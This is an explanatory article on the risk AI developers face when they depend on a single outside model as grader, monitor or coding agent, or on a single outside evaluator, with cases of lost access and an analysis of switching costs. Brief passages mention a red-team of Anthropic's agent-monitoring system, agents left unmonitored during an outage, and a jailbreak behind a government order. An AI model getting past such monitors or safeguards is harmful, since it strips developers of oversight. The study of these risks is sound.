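# Reliance on a single outside model or evaluator in AI development

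## What is concentration risk in AI development?

Concentration risk is the risk that one supplier's failure, withdrawal or error does serious harm because too much depends on that supplier. Banks have long faced this risk, since a bank that lends most of its money to one borrower can fail if that borrower defaults. AI developers face a similar risk because they rent other companies' models to help build their own and bring in outside organisations to test whether the finished model is dangerous.

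A small developer with thirty staff might put 20,000 risky prompts to its new model before each release. Thirty people can't read that many answers, so the developer sends them to a larger company's model, which marks each one safe or unsafe. The developer releases the new model only if fewer than 0.5 percent of the answers are marked unsafe. Nobody on the staff could build a realistic test of hacking ability, so the developer pays a single outside firm to run one.

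If the larger company withdraws its model, training continues and the product already on sale keeps running, but the developer can no longer produce the number its release rule requires. Another company's model could grade the answers by that afternoon, but it would be stricter on some prompts and more lenient on others, and the developer chose the 0.5 percent limit based on how the old model graded. If the testing firm closes instead, the developer has no cyber result and must wait, write a weaker test itself, or ship without one. Losing either supplier can delay the release, even though neither helped build the model.

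### The jobs that outside models and evaluators do

A provider is a company that supplies access to a model which the user does not control, usually through an API, an interface over which one program calls another. Inside a developer, a provider's model can do several jobs:

- As a coding agent, it writes, runs and repairs software, including the code that trains and tests the developer's own models.
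- As a model judge, it grades the outputs of another system, like the safety grader above.
- As a monitor, it reads what another AI system is doing, often while that system works, and flags anything that looks harmful.
- As a source of training data, it writes examples from which the developer's own model learns.
- As a product component, it answers the developer's customers directly, inside a product that carries the developer's name.

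Dependence on a provider for training data continues after the contract ends. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that one system's outputs increasingly become another's inputs or training data, and that nothing in those outputs marks which provider they came from. A developer that later learns of a fault in the provider's model may be unable to identify the affected examples unless it kept its own records. For models used as product components, the paper gives the hypothetical example of a retailer whose support chatbot stays online but refuses ordinary questions about cleaning products or BB guns, because the company that supplies the underlying model treats those topics as off limits.

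An evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or checks its safety practices. Most of this work so far consists of capability tests, which measure whether a model can do things such as break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the evaluator accesses a version of the model through an API, typically before release. Sometimes the developer supplies a variant without the usual refusals, so that the test measures what the model can do rather than what it is willing to do. Evaluators also run safeguard tests, in which they try to get past the developer's protections on a model.

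The newest job for outside evaluators is auditing developers' practices. In March 2026, a staff member of the evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment, meaning one in which the evaluator has roughly an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. They list the evaluator's growing familiarity with the developer's systems as a benefit because it speeds up incident response. A replacement evaluator would start without that familiarity. Evaluators also depend on models. When METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in the summer of 2026, they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

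Two kinds of document set out how these jobs affect a developer's decisions. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it requires before going on. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares early detailed examples from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All of them name the harms they cover, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and commit the developer to checking whether a model is approaching a capability threshold, a level of ability that could enable catastrophe. If so, the developer has to tighten its safeguards, starting with security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A later edition lists twelve such policies.

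A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The contents vary a good deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' safety frameworks, marks one developer down because its cards would give only the model's performance on public benchmarks.

The effect of losing an evaluator depends on the wording of the developer's framework. If the framework forbids release without an outside test, the developer cannot release its model. But Charnock and colleagues quote frameworks in which OpenAI promises outside evaluation "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate". Under such wording, a developer that loses its evaluator can still release the model without the outside check, to the detriment of whoever would have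 relied on it.

### Four questions about a supplier

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on technology risk at banks and other financial firms, defines concentration risk. A firm has this risk when it depends so heavily on critical technology suppliers that the "unavailability, failure or other type of shortfall" of one could endanger the firm's critical functions or cause it large losses. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) gives examples of what "other type of shortfall" could include for AI models. A firm with one provider depends on that provider's prices, acceptable use rules and schedule for retiring old models, as well as on its servers staying up.

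A developer can assess the concentration risk from a particular supplier by asking how critical the supplier's job is, whether a substitute exists, how long switching would take, and whether anyone would notice the loss.

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, defined an AI service as critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal duties. Because criticality varies between firms and changes over time, the board says firms should reassess it periodically. For an AI developer, the commitments in its safety framework should count among these duties. A firm can also come to depend critically on a provider without noticing, through several smaller uses. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, gives the example of a bank that uses one provider's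 model for a customer-service assistant, several internal office tools and the reading of documents from new customers. Perhaps none of these uses is critical alone, but they would all fail together if the model did.

Shelby sorts dependencies by how replaceable they are. A dependency is "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the firm could fall back on something worse, such as a manual process, and "irreducible" if nothing else will do. The small developer's coding agent is probably substitutable. Its judge is degradable if staff can grade a sample of 500 answers by hand, and its cyber evaluator is irreducible if no other firm has a comparable test. A dependency's category can change over time. Shelby describes a bank that replaces its old rule-based system for watching transactions with a machine-learning model, then scraps the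 old system and is left without a fallback. A developer likewise loses its fallback when it lets its last experienced human graders go.

Hudson estimates how much worse a substitute would be by comparing the public benchmark scores of the model in use and the best model from a different provider. He rates 288 models on a scale where the average is 50 and every 10 points is one standard deviation. A drop of 2 points is a nuisance, but a drop of 10 is much more serious. This comparison is good enough for drawing up a shortlist, and Hudson claims no more than that. Public benchmarks don't measure how often a new judge would agree with the old one on a developer's own safety prompts, which is most of what matters when replacing a judge.

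Exit time is how long it takes to switch to a replacement that works as well as the job requires. Changing the model's name in the code takes a minute, but checking the new judge's grades against the old ones might take six weeks, which would make the exit time six weeks. Whether that is too long depends on how long the developer can wait. British financial regulators require firms to set a limit of this kind, called an "impact tolerance", for each important service. A developer might tolerate a week without a coding agent but perhaps only minutes without a monitor, because AI agents would be working unwatched unless the developer had arranged for them to stop when the monitor does.

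### Outages and silent errors

Shelby worries less about outages, which everybody notices, than about what he calls silent degradation, where a model keeps returning prompt, correctly formatted answers while their quality declines. He gives the example of a lender that starts using its credit model on a new type of customer. The service becomes, in his words, "continuously available and continuously wrong", because the model scores every application on time and all the dashboards show normal operation while the scores are wrong.

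A change in the small developer's judge can reverse a release decision. Suppose that 120 of the 20,000 answers (0.6 percent) are unsafe, and ignore false alarms. A judge that catches 95 percent of them reports 114, or 0.57 percent, and the developer stops the release. Then the provider updates its model, and the judge catches only 80 percent. It now reports 96 unsafe answers, or 0.48 percent, and the developer releases its own model. The developer sees no error message, and 0.48 percent looks like an ordinary result. Losing the judge altogether would have delayed the release, which was the right outcome in this case.

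For a job that decides whether something goes ahead, a silent error can be much worse than an outage. Shelby concedes that the error is also much harder to catch when the developer uses the model through someone else's interface and its version can change without notice. His cases are constructed, and he doesn't count how often silent errors happen compared with outages. His argument establishes that a developer should look for both, but not how to split the effort between them.

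### One firm's dependence and an industry's

Even if a developer answers all four questions well, its industry can still be at risk. Fifty developers might use the same model as their judge and have the same second provider as a fallback. Each plan is sensible on its own, but if the first provider fails, all fifty developers will switch to the second at once, and it may not have the capacity. Shelby makes the general point that no single firm can see this risk, because it would need to know its competitors' arrangements as well as its own.

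If one evaluator tests the models of several laboratories and its cybersecurity test has a blind spot, all of those laboratories receive the same false reassurance, and comparing results makes them more confident in it. A developer that relies completely on a tiny evaluator with no other clients faces a serious risk, but its reliance doesn't put the rest of the industry at risk.

Surveys in finance have measured concentration at the industry level. The Financial Stability Board, citing surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that the top three model providers made up 44 percent of the providers that British financial firms named in 2024, up from 18 percent in 2022. Those firms are banks and insurers, so the figures are limited evidence about AI laboratories, but they show how quickly a market can become concentrated while each customer makes its own choice.

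### Counting suppliers, and why the count misleads

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. Write each supplier's share as a fraction of the total, square the shares and add them up:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A developer that gives 80 percent of its model spending to one provider and 10 percent to each of two others has H = 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. Competition authorities usually calculate H from percentages, which gives 6,600. An H of 0.66 means that two dollars picked at random from the budget, with replacement, have a 66 percent chance of having gone to the same provider.

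With n equal suppliers the index is 1/n, so its reciprocal gives an effective number of suppliers. Here that is 1/0.66, or about 1.5. The developer has three suppliers, but its spending is as concentrated as if it had one and a half equal ones. This is because squaring the shares gives more weight to the largest supplier, which contributes 0.64 of the 0.66, while the two small ones together contribute only 0.02.

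That same property makes the index misleading for this purpose. A different developer might split 98 percent of its budget equally between two providers of coding agents and spend the last 2 percent on a model judge from a third. The index is 0.49² + 0.49² + 0.02², which is about 0.48, or roughly 2.1 effective suppliers. That looks fairly safe, and the two coding providers can cover for each other. But the judge decides every release, and it adds only 0.0004 to the index. The judge is cheap because it reads a batch of answers before each release, while the coding agents run all day. Its price depends on how much text it processes, regardless of how important its verdict is.

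A developer can fix this by calculating the index separately for each job. For judging, the third provider then has a share of 1, so the index is 1 and the developer can see that it has a single supplier. But a second source, meaning another supplier already qualified to do the same job, doesn't affect the index until the developer starts paying it. A developer that tested a backup judge last month therefore gets the same score as one that has never considered it. The index also counts two suppliers as separate even when they share a point of failure, for instance because both run on the same cloud or resell the same model. DORA addresses this second problem for banks. Under the text reproduced in Advisera's *Article 29*, a bank has to consider whether a new contract would leave several important services with one supplier or with "closely connected" ones.

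The Financial Stability Board suggests measuring concentration by the number of critical services that depend on a single provider or connected group, rather than by spending. By that measure, the developer with the cheap judge has a concentration problem. Someone must still decide which services are critical. British firms rated only about 16 percent of their third-party AI uses as highly material, so a count of all uses would mostly include less important ones. Substitutability, or how easily a provider can be replaced, is even harder to assess. When the board asked its members how they monitor AI suppliers, it found little evidence that any of them assessed substitutability in depth.

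## How do developers lose access to an outside model?

Developers can lose an outside model because a government forbids its use, because the provider no longer wants them as a customer, or because the company that resells the model to them prefers a different model. Providers also retire old models, and their servers sometimes fail. The cause largely determines how much notice the developer gets. A small developer that needs six weeks to check a new judge model against its old one has enough time if the provider gives two months' notice, but not if access ends the same day.

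### A government order: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models for every customer without notice, after receiving a US government directive about them at 5:21 pm Washington time that day. Claude Fable 5 was available to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, a more advanced model for cybersecurity, had tighter limits on who could use it.

The directive covered fewer people than the shutdown did. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government required it to suspend access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. This was an export control, a rule about who may receive or use a technology, and it did not bar Americans from using either model. But The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked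 Export Controls* (2026) explains that the rule took effect at once and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Anthropic could therefore be sure of complying only by shutting everyone out.

An American developer with an all-American staff therefore lost a model it could still legally use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need their own nationality checks. Such checks might let some staff keep using a model under a future order, if the provider could rely on them. A laboratory with many foreign engineers would still lose the model for part of its workforce.

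Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It said that the government's letter contained no specifics, and that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws in it, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. That account comes from the company with the most to lose. Who was right made little practical difference to customers, who lost the model either way. Asking beforehand whether Anthropic was on good terms with regulators would also have told them little, because the company had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

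Anthropic put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions, but it gave no figure for how much of their work relied on Fable 5. The easiest substitute was an older Anthropic model, because the directive did not cover the company's other models and a customer could keep the same contract and interface. Moving to a competitor's newest model was harder. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A developer that kept a second American provider as a backup could have been unable to use either provider's best model.

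Access returned in stages. On 27 June, Anthropic announced that the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a set of organisations, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. For some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, Fable 5 would now fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026).

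If the small developer had used Fable 5 as its judge and started checking a replacement on 13 June, it would have been less than halfway through when access to Fable 5 returned. Waiting would have taken less work, but nobody could have known that on 13 June, when Anthropic was promising only to restore access "as soon as possible".

### A change of ownership: Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that lets users choose among AI models to write and edit software. SpaceX, whose AI unit includes the model developer xAI, agreed to buy Cursor's developer for $60 billion in June 2026 and completed the purchase in August, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November.

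In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It cited Twitter's breach of its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited period to cancel after Cursor changed owners. A change-of-control clause like this lets a provider end the contract even if the customer has paid its bills and followed the rules.

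OpenAI's stated reason may not be its only one. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) treats the decision as a competitive move that would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. Both explanations fit the facts, so a customer trying to predict the next withdrawal has reason to watch for either.

Before it stopped supplying models, OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, which it said was the most their contract provided for. Anyone who knew about the contract's change-of-control clause could have started preparing in June, when SpaceX announced its acquisition of Cursor. Cursor's customers were worse placed because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out, they depended on a contract they had never seen. The notice applied only to models Cursor already had, and OpenAI refused to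 supply any future ones, starting with Astra, its next flagship.

It is hard to tell how much of Cursor's work depended on OpenAI's models. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said that they accounted for about 5 percent of user traffic, according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026). But Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026), summarising a report in WIRED, says that OpenAI counted Cursor among its five biggest customers at the start of 2026 and valued the business at over $1 billion a year by the spring. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, objected that the volume of text a model processes does not indicate revenue, and asked Truell to show his calculation.

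The two figures don't necessarily conflict. They measure different things, possibly at different times, and a model with a small share of the traffic could have a larger share of the spending if it costs more to run. Neither figure shows how the loss would have affected individual users. If 5 percent of traffic went to OpenAI, every user may have sent it one request in twenty, and few would have been affected much, or one user in twenty may have sent it everything and would have had to replace their main tool.

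Cursor had substitutes, including Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI unit in July and put in every subscription plan. The Next Web concluded that the withdrawal hurt Cursor less than it would have in June, when SpaceX had only agreed to the purchase. According to IDC, users who specifically wanted OpenAI's models could keep using supported ones through their own API keys. An API key is a code that connects a program to the user's own account with the provider, so these users would have had to deal with OpenAI and pay it directly.

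On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. By then Cursor had become Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the product will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, under stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. OpenAI did not explain the reversal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays some guesses from TechCrunch, such as that OpenAI wanted the revenue before listing on the stock market, but says they are unconfirmed.

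The existing models were never shut off. A developer that moved all its work in October turned out not to have needed to, and one that did nothing kept its access. This outcome is only weak support for doing nothing, because the published plan until 12 November was to shut the models off, and for the next 20 days there was no published plan.

European law would have offered Cursor little help if the shutoff had gone ahead. Since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice and take their data and other assets with them within 30 days. The Next Web notes that nobody has ruled on whether access to an AI model counts as a cloud service under these rules. Even if it does, the rules protect customers that want to leave their provider, and Cursor faced being cut off by its provider.

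### Rivalry: Windsurf and OpenAI

Anthropic had made similar decisions a year earlier, with much less notice. In the spring of 2025, the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, another AI code editor. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice. He said that Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for the full capacity. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to keep it for lasting partners.

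Windsurf bought what access it could from other companies that host Claude models, but they couldn't supply enough. Windsurf took Claude away from its free users, let other users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and promoted Google's Gemini at a discount. It did not publish the share of its traffic that had gone to Claude.

Windsurf had lost a main supplier over a purchase by OpenAI that never happened. The deal collapsed in July, the AI company Cognition bought what remained of the business, and Windsurf got its access to Claude back. A change-of-control clause applies only once control changes, but a provider that can set a customer's capacity at will can cut it in response to a rumour.

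WIRED reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked API access to Claude that week for OpenAI, a direct competitor. OpenAI had been connecting Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models on tasks such as coding and on responses to dangerous requests. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had also been using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models.

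Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. To find out whether its new model refuses dangerous requests more often than the best alternative, a laboratory needs to run the alternative, and it can't get a closed model elsewhere if the owner refuses access. OpenAI's coding staff, by contrast, could use their own company's models instead. Anthropic's exception was a statement to the press, and Anthropic could also decide what counted as a safety evaluation.

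A clause about competing models poses little risk to a bank that uses Claude to read loan applications, but more to an AI developer, whose business is building models. The small developer uses its judge to check a product that may compete with the provider's own, so it would be wise to get written confirmation that the provider's terms allow this before making releases depend on the judge's verdicts.

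### Price and quality: Replit

A reseller's customers sometimes lose access to a model because the reseller drops the provider, even though the provider still offers the model. Replit, a platform where people build and publish software by describing it to an AI agent, had used Anthropic's Claude models to power that agent. In October 2026, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said at TechCrunch's Disrupt conference that Replit was no longer working with Anthropic, citing cost, partnership and model performance.

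It is doubtful that Replit had actually stopped working with Anthropic. UA.News' *Replit CEO Amjad Masad says company has stopped working with Anthropic*, which summarises TechCrunch's report, also cites an unnamed source familiar with the partnership who said it was continuing. TechCrunch found a Replit blog post from September that listed two Claude models as running in the live product, but this is weak evidence because Replit could have dropped them in the weeks between. A clarification that TechCrunch reported on 17 October is stronger evidence. According to Menow's *Replit privilégie OpenAI mais conserve Claude*, OpenAI had become Replit's preferred supplier, but Claude remained available and Replit's documentation still listed Claude models. Most likely, Replit had demoted Anthropic and its chief executive described this as ending the partnership.

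Forlini (2026), in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*, reports that an 80 percent cut in the price of OpenAI's Luna model helped convince Replit to use it for a free service. Masad said that Replit tests models on an internal benchmark and also publishes an open one, on which OpenAI's Sol and Astra consistently did better at creating applications from scratch. Replit had announced a partnership with OpenAI two months earlier, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Performance at creating new applications is also weak evidence of how well a model maintains existing ones.

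Replit was well prepared to shift work between suppliers. It documents a feature that runs the same request on up to four models, and its example shows Kimi K3, two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from three companies. Replit's *What's new* (2026) describes a router that chooses a model for each part of a job, balancing quality and cost. With such a router, a developer can change its preferred supplier without a shutdown, because the router sends more of the work elsewhere.

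That flexibility helps Replit more than it helps a customer who relies on one particular model. Paying customers can still pick a model in some modes, but users of the free mode get whatever the router selects. They get no notice period when the model changes, because Replit doesn't see the change as ending a service. Replit hasn't published how much of its work moved from Claude to OpenAI.

### Planned retirements

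Every customer who stays with a provider long enough will lose a model to retirement, because providers switch off old models to free limited computing power for newer ones. Anthropic's policy in 2025 promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. A developer that needs six weeks to move to another model would have at least 18 days to spare if it started as soon as the notice arrived.

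A provider may withdraw a model within months of releasing it. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. On 14 April it announced that it would remove the model from its API on 14 July, and it recommended GPT-4.1 as a replacement, saying it was cheaper and about as good or better at many tasks. The 91 days' notice was generous compared with the other cases. But a developer that had spent six weeks checking GPT-4.5 as a judge, starting on the day of its release, would have finished on 10 April, four days before the announcement. OpenAI had labelled the model a preview, which developers should take as a warning not to build a release rule on it.

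Unlike most of the other losses, a retirement is permanent, and negotiating doesn't help unless the customer is very large. But the developer knows the date and can usually run the old and new models side by side until then. This is very useful when the model is a judge, because the developer can have both models grade the same answers and see where their grades differ. After a sudden shutdown, the developer has only the old grades it happened to save.

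### Outages

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT and the API, failed or worked badly for a little over four hours. According to OpenAI's report, the cause was a new monitoring service meant to make its systems more reliable. The service ran on every machine in OpenAI's large computing clusters, and every copy sent demanding requests to the control plane, the software that manages a cluster. These requests overwhelmed the control planes. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they could not quickly remove the service because they needed the control planes to do so.

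OpenAI had tested the change on a smaller cluster, where it caused no trouble because the load grew with the size of the cluster. Customers got no notice, and the failure put all their work on OpenAI's models at risk at once. An older OpenAI model would have been a good substitute for a retired one, but it was no use in this case.

Four hours is about 0.05 percent of a year, so a provider could have an outage like this annually and still advertise 99.95 percent availability. The small developer could have run its judge the next morning, but a developer whose monitor went down would have had only minutes to replace it. The six-week check of a replacement can't be done during an outage, so a monitor needs a second source in place beforehand.

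### The cases compared

| Case | Cause | Notice | Substitute | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Government order | None | Older Anthropic models, some competitors' models | Fable 5 returned after 19 days |
| Cursor, August 2026 | Change of ownership | 76 days for existing models, none for new ones | Grok 4.5, or OpenAI models through users' own accounts | OpenAI extended access, then signed a new agreement |
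| Windsurf, June 2025 | Reported purchase by a rival | Under 5 days | Claude through other hosts, Gemini | Access returned after a different company bought Windsurf |
| OpenAI's use of Claude, August 2025 | Rivalry and an alleged breach of terms | None made public | Its own models for coding, none for testing Claude itself | Anthropic promised access for safety testing |
| Replit, October 2026 | Price and quality | None made public | OpenAI's models | Claude reportedly still available, but no longer preferred |
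| GPT-4.5 preview, April 2025 | Retirement | 91 days | GPT-4.1 | Permanent removal from the API |
| OpenAI outage, December 2024 | Technical failure | None | Another provider | Service returned after about four hours |

These cases can't show how often each cause occurs, because they were chosen to illustrate different causes and only include losses that became public. Suppose that in one year a hundred small developers each lose a model when a provider blocks their account, but the press reports only one of these losses. If the press also reports the year's only government order, a list drawn from the news would contain one of each, although blocked accounts were a hundred times as common. To correct for this, one would need to know how likely each kind of loss is to become public. Even a complete list of losses would give no rate without the number of developers who used outside models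 all year and lost none.

The outcomes may be just as unrepresentative. Cursor was worth over $1 billion a year to OpenAI, which may partly explain the extension on 12 November. A developer with thirty staff could not expect the same treatment. It can count some of its likely losses of access, because providers publish retirement dates and outage logs. They publish no such record of the accounts they block or the contracts they decline to renew.

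## What does it cost to switch, and when does a second supplier pay?

A developer can't look up how often providers cut customers off, but it can estimate what losing the model it relies on would cost, because that depends mostly on how it has used the model. Exit cost is everything a customer spends or loses in switching suppliers, including the cost of retesting. A customer is locked in when this cost is high enough to keep it from moving to a better supplier. Economists have studied lock-in for decades, mostly in markets such as banking, computers and razor blades, and much of what they found also applies to AI models.

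### Low prices first, high prices later

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) say that a buyer faces a switching cost when changing sellers would mean repeating an investment it made for the current one. The small developer made such an investment when it spent six weeks checking its judge. Its staff learned how one particular model grades, and that knowledge is of little use with another model.

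Their simplest model of such a market has two identical sellers, one buyer and two periods, say years. Serving the buyer costs a seller c₁ in the first year and c₂ in the second, and switching costs the buyer s. In the second year, the seller that already has the buyer can charge just under c₂ + s, because its rival can't profitably charge less than c₂ and the buyer would also have to pay s to switch. Winning the buyer in the first year is therefore worth an extra s, so competition pushes the first-year price down to c₁ − s.

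Suppose a supplier spends $100,000 a year to serve a developer, and switching suppliers would cost the developer $60,000. The developer pays $40,000 in the first year and $160,000 in the second. The total is $200,000, the same as it would have paid with no switching cost. But if it budgeted for the first-year price in both years, it is $120,000 short in the second.

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, argues that in real markets the early discount may be smaller than the later overcharge. Sellers with established customers tend to leave each other's customers alone, and buyers who expect to be locked in also care about future prices, so a price cut today wins fewer of them. Low early prices followed by high later ones also distort what people buy. In Klemperer's example, when printers are cheap and ink is expensive, people buy too good a printer and then print too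 little. A developer with free introductory credits might similarly build its tests around an expensive judge, then grade too few answers once the credits run out. Klemperer acknowledges little convincing evidence from real markets on whether switching costs raise profits, though a few laboratory experiments suggest that they do.

How easily a provider can raise prices for a locked-in AI developer depends on whether it negotiates prices or publishes them. It is easiest when the provider negotiates each price separately, because it can then charge old customers more than new ones. A provider with one public price list has to weigh the extra money from locked-in customers against the new customers it would lose by charging more. New customers matter more while the market is growing quickly, which gives a small developer on the public price list some protection. A developer with a negotiated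 contract has less protection when the contract comes up for renewal.

The economist Oliver Williamson described the same problem from the buyer's side. Several suppliers may compete on equal terms for a contract, but the winner then has an advantage because the buyer starts making investments that only work with that supplier. He called this the "fundamental transformation". Hold-up occurs when one party uses such an advantage to demand better terms. A provider could do this by raising the price, cutting how many requests a customer may send, or narrowing the permitted uses.

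Williamson's theory suggests doing highly specialised work in-house, so that no outside supplier can exploit the firm's dependence on it. Klotz (2026) argues in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* that AI has weakened this option. A firm that builds its own software with AI coding agents owns the code but still depends on an outside company's AI to maintain it. Similarly, if the small developer trained its own judge on the provider's grades, it would own the judge but would need the provider again whenever it wanted grades for a new type of prompt.

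### What a developer has to redo

Hopkins and colleagues observe that applications built around one model's quirks can be costly to transplant to another. For a developer, the costs of replacing a model include:

- Prompts and tools. Staff have usually adjusted the wording of their instructions until one model followed them reliably. Another model may misread the same wording, format its answers differently or call the developer's software tools in the wrong way.
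- Fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. With a closed model, the customer keeps the examples but usually can't take the tuned model away, so it has to pay for the training again.
- Stored embeddings, which are numerical representations of text that only work with the model that made them.
- Staff habits. Engineers learn which tasks a coding agent handles well and which of its mistakes to look for. With a new agent, they start by trusting it in the wrong places.
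- Safety tests. A developer whose own product contains the provider's model has to test the product again, and one that uses the model as a judge has to check the new grades against the old ones or against people's.
- A period of running both models, during which the developer pays two bills and someone has to investigate each disagreement.

A developer that later returns to its old supplier has to pay some of these costs again. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a buyer pays once for each supplier, from transactional costs, which it pays at every switch. Learning to write prompts for a second model is mostly a learning cost, so a developer that has done it can move back and forth fairly cheaply, at least until one of the models changes. Fine-tuning can be either kind of cost, depending on whether the old provider has kept the tuned model.

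Economists have estimated switching costs in other markets. Farrell and Klemperer cite estimates of about 4 percent of the loan for Norwegian bank customers and $3.43 for American households changing their breakfast cereal, more than the price of any box of the cereal. The closest comparison to AI is a study of US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s. The agencies tended to stay with their existing vendors even after the study controlled for other reasons to prefer them. These studies mostly assume that buyers ignore the future, so the figures are rough.

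None of those figures can be applied to language models. Klotz's own analysis is conceptual, and he says that AI-assisted development is too new for large-scale empirical study. A developer would learn more from its own small experiment. It could take 200 prompts that work with its present model and run them unchanged on a candidate. If 140 still give acceptable results, 70 percent of the prompts are portable to that model. An engineer could then spend two days fixing the other 60. If the number of working prompts rises to 190, the remaining gap is small, but if it only reaches 150, the developer has found a real obstacle early enough to deal with it.

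### Embeddings

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so a program can search by meaning by turning a question into a vector and finding the stored vectors closest to it. Suppose the small developer stores vectors for 50 million passages of training text. It uses them to find passages that resemble its safety test questions and removes those passages before training to keep the test fair.

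Vectors from two different models can't be compared, because each model has its own coordinate system. In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, model A represents "how to pick a lock" as (1, 0) and "opening a lock without the key" as (0.8, 0.6). Their similarity is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The maximum for vectors of this length is 1, so the two phrases are close.

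Model B arranges the phrases the same way but rotated a quarter turn, so their vectors are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is still 0.8, and model B works just as well as model A. But if the developer compares model A's vector for the first phrase with model B's vector for the second, it gets a similarity of 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6, which makes two phrases with nearly the same meaning look almost like opposites.

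Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Two models often produce vectors of different lengths, which makes the calculation impossible. The models also differ in which texts they represent as similar, so no simple rotation converts one set of vectors exactly into the other. A developer can train a small program to translate the old vectors approximately, but that loses some accuracy, and a search for leaked test questions may need that accuracy.

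Otherwise the developer has to process the whole collection again. If the passages average 400 tokens (words or parts of words), the collection comes to 20 billion tokens. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million, the new vectors cost only $2,000. The time is more of a nuisance, because if the provider limits the customer to a million tokens a minute, the job takes 20,000 minutes, or about two weeks. Staff also have to choose a new cut-off for how similar is too similar, because a score of 0.85 from the new model doesn't mean the same thing as 0.85 from the old one. If the developer kept the vectors but threw away the original text, it can't make new vectors at all.

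With enough notice, the developer can build the new collection while the old one is still in use. If the supplier withdraws the model suddenly, the developer still has the 50 million old vectors on its own disks but can't search them, because every new question has to go through the same model that produced them. The developer then has no search for two weeks. It can avoid this by choosing an open-weight embedding model, meaning one whose weights are published so that anyone can keep a copy and run it.

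### Replacing an evaluator

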